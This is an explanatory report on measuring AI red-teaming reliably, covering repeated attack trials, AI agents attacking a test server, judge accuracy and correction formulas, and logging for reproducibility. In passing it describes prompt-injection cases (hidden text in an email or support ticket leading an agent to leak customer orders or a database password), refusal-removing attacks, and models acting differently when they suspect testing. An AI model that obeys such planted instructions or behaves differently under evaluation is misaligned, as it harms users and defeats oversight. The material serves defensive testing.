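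Random variation also changes whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the outcome varied between refusal, partial compliance and compliance across those combinations. The model refused 83% of the time overall, but that average doesn't show how many prompts had varying outcomes. When the researchers used a different model as the judge, the share of unstable prompts fell from 32% to 27%, so some of the apparent instability depends on the judge.

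### Fifty tries at each attack

Automated red-teaming tools usually generate many attacks and try each one once. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) tried each attack fifty times. They used GPT-4o to write 384 attacks on a simulated application, also built on GPT-4o, and ran 19,200 trials with fresh random seeds. Most of the researchers worked for Fuel iX, a product of TELUS Digital, which paid for the study.

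Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, and a smaller group succeeded much more often. A single try can't show which group an attack belongs to, because an attack that works 10% of the time will occasionally succeed and one that works 80% of the time will occasionally fail. Trying each attack once should still give about the same average success rate as trying each one many times, so repetition helps only if a team wants to know which attacks are dependable, as an engineer does before a repair.

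Freenor and colleagues also tested whether this extra information was useful. They picked pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and had GPT-4o use the contrast to improve the attack-writing model's instructions. The resulting attacks succeeded more often than attacks developed the same way from single-try results. So, at least for the one model they tested, the repeated measurements carried information that single tries had missed.

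They chose 384 attacks to estimate the overall rate to within 5 percentage points, and limited the repetitions of each attack to 50 mainly to save computing time. They report that further repetitions barely changed the rates of individual attacks. But 50 tries give only a rough rate for each attack. An attack that succeeds in 25 of them has a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%.

The experiment also mixes variation in the target's answers with variation in the judge's scores. Like the target, the judge was GPT-4o running at temperature 1. If an attack succeeded in 30 of its 50 tries, the target may have complied 30 times, or the judge may have scored similar answers differently. Scoring one saved answer 50 times would have shown how much of the variation came from the judge.

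### When the attacker is a model

Red teams also use AI agents as attackers, and an agent that improvises adds its own variation to the results. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each try 100 times to break into a purpose-built server with three weakly protected services, using up to 25 rounds of commands per attempt. The table shows how often each model broke into all three services.

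| Attacking model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server errors at the provider (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of rounds (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the job finished too soon (52 runs) |

GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes through the stages of the attack in its 100 runs, so a defender who watched one run would have learned little about the order of the stages in the next.

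Claude's figure shows how easily logs can be misread. In an earlier draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused on safety grounds in 42% of its runs, but withdrew the claim after a check of the full logs showed that all 91 recorded refusals, out of 1,135 calls, were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. Erdem's program had recorded these errors as refusals. They came back in about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had attacked the server for four rounds before an error arrived in the fifth.

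Server errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and the other 61 all ended in full success. Claude's success rate is therefore 61% if the interrupted runs count as failed attacks and 100% if they are excluded, which would move Claude from second place to first. Erdem argues that the outage does not bias Claude's success rate, but the published 61% probably understates what the model could do because it counts the interrupted runs as failures.

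The outage also got worse during the night of the test. Claude broke into the web service in 84% of its first fifty runs and 54% of its last fifty. Someone who saw only those two figures might have concluded that Anthropic had changed the model.

Erdem found a second mistake by reading the program's code. The program set the temperature to 0.3 for the other three models but sent no temperature to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Comparisons of how much the models' methods varied therefore cannot include Claude.

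Erdem recommends running each combination of model and target at least 30 times and recording provider errors separately. Erdem calculates that 30 runs still leave an interval of about 18 points either side of a rate near 50%, which is enough to detect only large differences. If ten of the retailer's fifty runs had timed out before the agent read the email, excluding them would raise the leak rate from 14% (7 in 50) to 17.5% (7 in 40).

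### What the testers are told to look for

A second team may test the same target with the same attacking model but follow different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, the range of harms they named, and whether they gave examples. Some simply told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others gave a detailed list of harms.

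To measure the effect, they had a model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for three areas of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against five target models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged all of them.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
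|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| How precisely they name the harm | Broadly 18.3%, more narrowly 16.1%, one specific harm 17.3% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Naming one specific harm in the instructions raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for physical harm, a difference that the averages for precision hide. The drop was especially large on the well-guarded model GLM-5.2, where the success rate was 13.9% when the instructions said only "physical harm" and 5.3% when they asked for steps to make the poison ricin. Testers given the more alarming ricin instructions would therefore have reported results that made the same model look safer.

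Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target affected success. A typical change in the area of harm (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because there were only three areas of harm and five targets.

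The evidence is strongest for the effects of the area of harm and how precisely it was specified, because the researchers varied both by design. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so a text with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The statistical model also does not group attacks that came from the same version of the instructions, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a stronger, unnamed commercial model as the attacker and as the target. All the testers were models, so the experiment does not show how much people would respond to the same changes.

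Feffer and colleagues recommend that teams disclose the instructions they gave testers. If publishing the exact wording would help attackers, a team can describe the instructions in terms of the thirteen features. The retailer's report should at least state whether the testers were told to look for any failure or specifically for other customers' orders. In the second case, a report that mentions no fraudulent refunds is not evidence that the agent would refuse to make them.

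A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it does in use. Repeating the test will not reveal the difference if the model recognises every repetition as a test.

### Eight judges on the same answers

The experiments so far all relied on a judge to decide which attacks had worked. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers make that decision in 76 red-teaming papers. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the model doing the judging.

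They then collected answers from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, to 520 harmful requests. One set of 1,040 answers came from an attack called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request. The first author read all 1,040 and labelled 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. Eight automated judges from the reviewed papers scored the same answers. The simplest searched for 37 typical refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if none appeared. Three others were classifiers, models built to detect harmful text, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts.

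Wan and colleagues published the misses and false alarms, from which the last two columns follow.

| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 22% |
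| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.8% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 83% |

OpenAI Moderation gave a success rate of 5.6%, one percentage point above the human figure. But only 13 of the 58 successes it flagged were right, and it missed 35 of the 48 that the human reader found. The rates were close because the 45 false successes nearly offset the 35 missed ones. The GPT-4o judge with the 1-to-5 scale flagged 48 successes, the same number as the human reader, but 16 of them were wrong and it missed 16 others.

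A nearly correct rate can therefore come from mostly wrong cases. That may not matter to someone who needs only the rate and knows that the errors will cancel again next time, but it matters to an engineer who has to repair the failures. In OpenAI Moderation's 58 cases, the engineer would find 45 answers that needed no repair, and 35 real failures would be missing.

The usual measure of a judge's quality, the share of verdicts on which it agrees with a person, would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human reader on 960 of the 1,040 answers, or 92%. A judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 95%, because failures were so common. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

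$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two judges gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation and 0.81 for the best judge, GPT-4o answering yes or no with criteria.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly every answer fails. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three judges scored a weak model's responses to attacks, and the model almost always failed. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, yet their kappas were slightly below zero. The paper gives the sample as 45 prompts, but the percentages fit only the 30 prompts of its pilot. If the sample was 30, one judge passed 1 answer, another passed 3, and they never passed the same one. With so few passes, kappas near zero are weak evidence of how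 the judges would handle a more even mix of passes and failures. Khandelwal recommends reporting disagreement by type of task, which was 0% for reasoning and 33% for following instructions.

Wan and colleagues trace the disagreements among their judges to several causes. Some judges applied different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Some verdicts were mistakes. For example, OpenAI Moderation, which saw only the answer, not the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff for success also mattered, since the same scores gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 out of 5 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

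Changing the judge could also change which model looked safer. The human reader found little difference between the two models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Llama-3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3) but more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% and 7.7%). All eight judges agreed that a second attack, which alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing, succeeded far more often than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

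The human labels come from one person, who wrote the rules after a pilot round and could not check every factual claim. Another reader might have found 40 successes or 60, and some of the "misses" and "false alarms" come from differences in definition. The paper therefore treats the labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. It recommends that researchers state what they count as harm, choose a judge that fits that definition, check it on a small labelled sample, and report its prompt, version and cutoff. It also suggests trying more than one judge when comparing models or attacks.

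### A scanner's built-in judges

Companies that cannot afford a red team often use a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends a model thousands of prepared attacks and reports a success rate for each category. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner, in *When Scanners Lie*. About 82% of Garak's judges are fixed rules, such as a search for certain words.

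The Fujitsu researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and saved about 23,000 answers. They compared Garak's own verdicts with those of Grok-4.1, acting as a general-purpose judge, and treated disagreement above 5% as a warning. Disagreement exceeded that threshold in 22 categories, and in six of them the two judges disagreed on more than half the answers. The rate ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

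To estimate which judge was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check every answer in the 22 doubtful categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time. However, GPT-5.2 may share some of Grok's tendencies. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 with human labels on only 200 answers, and one of them supplied those labels. They found 93% agreement, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. The gap between Garak and Grok is large enough that Garak's judges are probably worse overall, but the exact accuracies are less certain.

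In the Misleading category, Garak's rule matched GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time. Random guessing would do far better, so their definitions of success were probably opposite. Checking a few answers by hand would reveal such a fault immediately.

Erez and colleagues support replacing judges selectively, because Garak's rules did better than Grok in 4 of the 22 categories. Replacing the few worst judges raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and replacing a further group raised it to 89% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, and replacing them all lowered it slightly, at an extra cost of $5.25. They also tried a majority vote of three models, which scored 88% and did not beat Grok alone. Running several judges helps find doubtful categories, but two weaker judges can outvote the best one and make the verdicts worse.

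### Checking the judge first

A judge's accuracy on one test is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with the majority verdict of human readers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, though 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. But in Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier, which was also trained for this kind of task, missed 44% of the successful attacks, more than any of the four GPT-4o judges.

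*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the accuracy of many judges fell almost to chance when the attacks and target models changed. It explains that researchers usually test a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, but attacks can produce garbled or unusual text, and each target model has its own way of writing.

An attacker can also target the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* altered harmful answers until the judges changed their verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. The paper recommends that red teams test their judge this way and use a human-labelled sample to report its precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that it flags).

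It also recommends correcting the success rate for precision. That correction alone removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the classifier missed. It would reduce OpenAI Moderation's rate from 5.6% to 1.3%, well below the 4.6% based on human judgments. Recovering the full rate also requires dividing by recall.

### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate and $p$ the rate that the judge reports. The judge recognises a real success with probability $q_1$ (its sensitivity, the same thing as recall) and a failed attack with probability $q_0$ (its specificity). Its reported successes are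 the real ones it catches plus the failed ones it wrongly flags:

$$p = q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also does, gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

where the hats mark estimates from data. To obtain $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_0$, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored.

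Suppose an automated judge found the retailer's 7 leaks in 50 runs, and that on a labelled sample it caught 80% of real leaks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. The corrected leak rate is $(0.14-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or 12%. If the judge wrongly flagged 15% of harmless runs, the formula would give a negative number. That judge would flag an average of 7 or 8 runs in 50 even if the agent never leaked anything, so the 7 flagged runs would not show that the agent leaks.

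A corrected rate also needs a wider interval than a raw one, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. For a labelled sample with $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ failed attacks, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\hat J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}(1-\hat\theta)^2+\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\hat\theta^2\right]$$

Here $\hat J$ is the denominator of the correction formula. The first term in the brackets comes from the test itself, and the others come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. When successes are rare, $\theta$ is small and the middle term is usually much larger than the last, so a team should put most of its labelling effort into failed attacks to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide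 the remaining labelling.

If the retailer's team had labelled 100 real leaks and 100 harmless runs, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval from 0% to about 29%, compared with 7% to 26% without the correction. The corrected interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that it no longer rules out an agent that never leaks. The correction would also have required 200 labelled transcripts for a test of only 50, so for a test of this size it makes more sense for a person to read all 50.

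The correction is more useful when a judge scores many thousands of answers, but the number of human labels still limits its precision. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones, and gives a rate of 30%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, however many answers the judge scores.

### Where the correction fails

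The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is called Youden's $J$ and measures how much better the judge is than chance. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags answers at random. Dividing by a smaller $J$ magnifies every error in the estimates.

Lee and colleagues show that a team can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it tests if the judge's errors depend only on whether the attack really succeeded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing them can make comparisons between models wrong if the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. In tests on biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting with shared error rates in these tests reversed one comparison, so the worse model was confidently ranked higher. In simulations with a weak judge and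 a large difference in $J$, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

Wan and colleagues' counts show how severe this can be in red teaming. Of OpenAI Moderation's 45 false alarms, 34 were on answers from Llama-3. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 7% for Llama-3 and 2% for Llama-2. If a tester ignores the difference and uses the error rates from all 1,040 answers, the formula does this:

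| Target | Human labels | OpenAI Moderation, raw | OpenAI Moderation, corrected with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.2% | 3.5% | −4.8% |
| Llama-3 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |

The two corrected figures average to the right overall rate, 4.6%, but each is further from its true value than the raw figure was. One is impossible, and the other is nearly three times too high.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. The interval must include zero for the models to share error rates, but this does not prove that sharing is safe. Fiedler also tested an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled answers for each model and uses the judge's scores to make the estimate more precise. It worked better with weak judges, but it needs new labels for every model.

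The formula is of almost no use when the judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the judge independently. A judge that misses every failure will report 0% whether or not the agent is safe. The title refers to a judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper warns that this figure counts patterns, not individual conversational turns, so it only roughly indicates how many failures the judge missed.

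A judge that weak would make the retailer's retest less informative. The 50 clean runs after the repair put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 6% if the judge detects every leak. If it detects only one in five, the limit rises to 29%, above the 14% the team measured before the repair.

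## Guidance and tools: what must be logged so that others can check

Without the testing program's record of every reply and its timing, Erdem could not have corrected the false claim that Claude had refused to attack. If the retailer's red team had kept only the figure of 7 in 50 and a screenshot of one leak, nobody outside the team could recheck the verdicts, look for server errors or resend the same email.

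A log is the saved record of a run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everything a run leaves behind: what the model received, what it wrote, what its tools returned, and details such as times and error codes.

### The record of one trial

A full record of one of the retailer's seven leaks might look like this.

| Field | Entry for trial 23 | Doubt it answers |
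|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version name, provider, 9 June 2026, 14:07 UTC | Has the model changed since the test? |
| Instructions | Full text of the agent's standing instructions | Did anyone tell the agent to protect customers' data? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed available | Did unusual settings cause the leak? |
| Conversation | The raw email with its hidden text, and the agent's reply | Did the attack really say what the report claims? |
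| Tool calls and results | Order search returned order 1182, then the agent sent an email | Did the agent leak a real order or invent one? |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, version of 2 June | Did something other than the email mislead the agent? |
| Accounts and data | Before: customer A sends the email, and order 1182 belongs to customer B. After: one email sent, nothing else changed | Was the sender entitled to the order? Did an earlier trial leave anything behind? |
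| Filters in force | All production filters on, security alerts muted | Would the live system have stopped the leak? |
| Attempt number | 23 of 50 in the final run | How many tries did the leak take? |
| Failed attempts | Equally full records of the 43 runs without a leak, and of 11 earlier wordings | Did the team keep only its successes? |
| Errors | None | Did a server fault affect the outcome? |
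| Judge and verdict | Rule version 3, "customer B's order details in an outgoing email": success | Would another judge agree? |

Erdem published exact version names, but gpt-4o-mini, unlike claude-sonnet-4-20250514, doesn't include a release date, so an outsider also needs the date of the test. The outsider must know the provider too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that two companies may serve the same model with different abilities. For example, one may accept shorter texts or store the model's internal numbers less precisely.

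Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be difficult to reconstruct the instructions an agent saw, because part of the text comes from the test, part from the software around the model and part from the model's provider. The retailer's team should therefore save each request exactly as it went to the model, not just the template that produced it. This would also have exposed Erdem's missing temperature setting, because the saved request to Anthropic would have contained none.

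Tool calls are often the best evidence because they show what an agent did, however it describes its actions. In one example test from OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, white text hidden in a support ticket tells an agent to fetch the main database password and include it in its answer. The tester checks whether the agent called the password tool and then used any tool that sends data out.

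Tool calls can also show what happened in the runs without a leak. Suppose the retailer's agent looked up another customer's order in 20 of the 50 runs but emailed it in only 7. The leak rate would still be 14%, but the engineer would learn that the agent could open orders it should not have had access to. OWASP AI Exchange applies the same standard to agents that search document collections. If the search returns documents that the user has no right to see, the system fails the test even if the model does not use them.

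Tool results can also spoil a test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, whose error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could infer from the path that it was being tested, and researchers noticed the problem only later.

Kirgis and colleagues show how much a score can depend on faults in the test data. They reread the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers using a database and a written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an expected answer that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The test's usual score is the chance that an agent solves a task five times out of five. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8%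 to 40.0%. Removing these tasks was bound to raise the score because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent had failed, but they also checked each one by hand.

The log needs a separate entry for the filters in force because testers may change a system's defences. In an annex, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) suggests asking colleagues to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts during a test where necessary. This is sensible, since a test can set off many alarms, but the test then can't show whether the security team would have noticed the attack.

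Errors and unfinished runs can disappear when someone tidies the logs. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as a possible step in preparing logs for analysis, and kept only complete runs in their own example. This is reasonable for a study of how agents behave, but it changes the denominator of a success rate. A red team should clean a copy, keep the original, and state how many runs it removed and why.

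The log should also cover the judge. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the text that the judge received, its scoring instructions and its decision. An outsider can then see, for example, that the judge missed a leak because it saw only the agent's final message and not the email the agent sent.

### What the guidance asks for

Among the official guides, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) deals most directly with red-team records, which it covers in step 9 of 15. Teams that use an automated tool should keep every log it can produce. Teams that attack by hand should route their traffic through a proxy, a program that copies every attack passing through it. When an attack succeeds, they should also take screenshots of the output, the extent of the impact and any other traces of success. The institute wants these records partly so that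 the team can repeat the attack after a repair.

The red team's report of its results should give the date and time, the preconditions, the route of the attack and the scenarios. For each success, it should include the actual attack and response, the reason for judging it a success, and whether the system's operator noticed.

The reporting list does not include the number of tries. The institute's annex recommends trying the same attack several times, because it may work only after repeated attempts, but a team could follow the list exactly and still leave out the 43 runs that did not leak. OWASP AI Exchange does ask for the rate at which a finding recurred, along with the steps to reproduce it. It also tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and to report which kinds of threat they did not test.

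A sister project published the OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* (2026) on 20 October. The manual takes a team through eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that was open for comment in July. The draft's reporting phase used the attack success rate, the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. It also had teams turn successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun whenever they change the system. The retailer could do this with its email, as long as each test consists of many runs.

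NIST's guidance concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Its draft guide, AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Smith reports that the draft calls for evaluators to document what they want to measure, give confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond the test (*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026).

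NAAIMES built on NIST's draft and gives the most detailed list of what to log. It says evaluators should keep separate logs of the model's work and the judge's, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the testing code, the settings and the prompt templates. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and label each run as debugging, development or final. However, the guide does not cover red teaming. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, but says that many of its practices apply to agents too. An evaluator who followed the list could still omit the permissions of the retailer's agent and the state of the customers' accounts.

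The EU's Code of Practice is the most closely tied to a legal duty. NAAIMES summarises the Code's Appendix 3 as requiring evaluations to show internal validity (the test measured what it claims to), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. If a provider chooses to hand over its test data, code and a description of the environment, the regulator can check much more than a reader of the report that the Japanese institute describes.

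A missing temperature makes a rate hard to reproduce, but if the retailer's team has the outgoing email, and the address in it matches customer B's order, the leak happened whatever the temperature was. *Reporting and Communication*, a community handbook by cph-sec, goes too far when it warns that a finding is "effectively a hallucination of the red team process" if an engineer can't reproduce it because the red team failed to record the instructions or temperature.

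### What the tools save

Many teams leave the logging to their testing software. The Japanese guide's list of tools includes Inspect (UK AI Security Institute), PyRIT (Microsoft) and Garak (Nvidia). A testing tool can record only the data that passes through it, which depends on where it connects to the system being tested.

Inspect can run an agent inside a closed test environment. Dubois and colleagues used it to give agents 40 hacking challenges, ten times each, with a command line and a programming tool. Logs from such tests can contain the messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and sometimes file operations and network requests. Inspect stores the logs in a form researchers can search and filter straight away.

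PyRIT and Garak send attacks to a target and collect its replies. That covers most of the conversation with a plain chatbot. With the retailer's agent, either tool would capture the attack and the email that came back, but not the order search in between. The retailer would have to export records of the search from its own systems and match them to the attacks by time or trial number.

PromptSecurity, the testing framework in *SoK* (2025), logs each combination of model, attack, defence and judge so that readers can compare attacks. It saves the prompts, responses, verdicts, settings, number of queries, running time and timestamps. A reader can use the query counts to check whether two attacks had the same number of tries.

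None of these tools can record the state of a retailer's customer accounts unless someone connects the tool to those accounts, and none can detect a change that a provider makes behind its interface. A tool may also save different data from one release to the next. Before a long test, a team can run a single trial and ask a colleague who wasn't involved to fill in the table above from the saved files alone. The team will need another source for any row the colleague can't fill.

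### Replaying, re-running and rebuilding

An outsider can use a good record in three ways.

| Method | What the outsider does | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a transcript | Reads or rescores the saved run without calling the model | Whether the verdicts and the count are right | Whether the agent would do it again |
| Re-running the attack | Sends the same attack to the system as it is now | Whether the failure still happens, and how often | Whether a different rate comes from a changed system or a faulty first test |
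| Rebuilding the environment | Sets up a separate copy from the saved files and attacks it | Whether the record is complete, and which component causes the failure | Whether the live system behaves like the copy |

Replaying takes the fewest resources and can reveal a lot. Kirgis and colleagues used it to find the faulty airline tasks, and Erdem used it to find the server errors. But replaying produces no new trials, so only re-running and rebuilding can reproduce a finding in ACM's sense.

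Sometimes most readers can check a study only by replaying its logs. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes the materials behind a study in which language models attacked a simulated company network. Building the network takes a lot of computing resources, so the materials include logs from the original runs, which let people who can't build it repeat the data analysis. These readers can confirm that the published figures follow from the logs, but they have to trust that the logs are accurate.

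Erdem's published files support all three methods. They include the logs of all 400 runs, the programs that ran and analysed the attacks, and configuration files that standard software can use to build the same vulnerable server. Erdem held back some alternative instructions for a later study, but they played no part in these results. An exact re-run is possible only while the providers still offer the same models.

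An auditor can also combine replaying with re-running. The auditor gives the model the saved conversation up to just before the agent sent customer B's order, repeats this a hundred times, and counts how often the model takes the same step. Measuring this one decision takes little compute and sends no real email. The count is only weak evidence of how often the whole attack would succeed, because many full runs may never reach that point.

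### Models that change and systems that are live

*SoK* treats results from company-hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements", meaning that they describe the service on a particular day. The retailer's 14% is one such measurement. If the vendor has since retired the model, an outsider can replay the transcripts or test the model's successor, but cannot re-run the original test.

Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. NAAIMES recommends checking early in a test that a model's scores roughly match the developer's published ones, since a fault in the service can weaken a model without any visible sign. A red team could adapt this by sending a few dozen harmless questions on the day of the attack and saving the answers. If an outsider later sends the same questions and gets clearly different results, the model or the service has probably changed. Similar results are weaker evidence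 that nothing changed, because an update might affect only how the model treats hidden instructions.

When a team runs the retailer's test on a live agent, each successful trial sends somebody's order details to the wrong person, and a refund or changed address in one trial can alter the next. Teams usually test a copy of the system with invented customers instead, and reset it before every trial. But the more the copy differs from the real system, the less its results apply to that system. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to decide for each component whether to test it in live operation, in a rehearsal environment or in development, and outsiders need to know those choices. The institute also tells teams to delete temporary accounts and restore any relaxed defences after testing. A dated note of this would help an auditor who later finds the filters set differently from how they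 were during the test.

### Private and dangerous content in logs

The record of a privacy leak contains the leaked data, so sending the transcripts to an outside auditor may expose customer B a second time. If the retailer's team blacks out every name and address, the auditor can't tell whether the agent leaked a real order or made one up.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent tries to make other models reveal a secret code. The software that passes the replies back replaces the code with a fixed placeholder, so the attacking agent learns whether it succeeded but never sees the code. The retailer could do something similar by replacing customer B's address with the same label in both the order record and the leaked email. An auditor could then see that the addresses match without learning where customer B lives.

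Someone must still keep the originals so that others can check the labels against them. cph-sec's *Evidence Documentation and Chain of Custody* recommends keeping the original files, clearly marking any redacted copies, and limiting access to project members who need it. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that a team should protect its records and store them for a set period.

A log that lets an auditor repeat a working attack also lets a criminal repeat it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result but nothing that would help an attacker. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can see more under controls. Developers may need everything, including the weaknesses, to make repairs. Where evaluators have to withhold test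 data, ISED asks them to explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps to add invented examples.

Under this scheme the public can't verify a dangerous finding and has to rely on someone who can. Kirgis and colleagues likewise propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to logs, which addresses developers' worries about trade secrets and privacy. This works only if the evaluators are independent, so ISED also asks them to disclose their ties to the developer.

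### Showing that nobody altered or selected the log

A reader with full access may still suspect that the red team edited its files. The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, commonly using SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The cph-sec handbook recommends hashing each file as soon as the team captures it, and recording who passes the file to whom, when and how.

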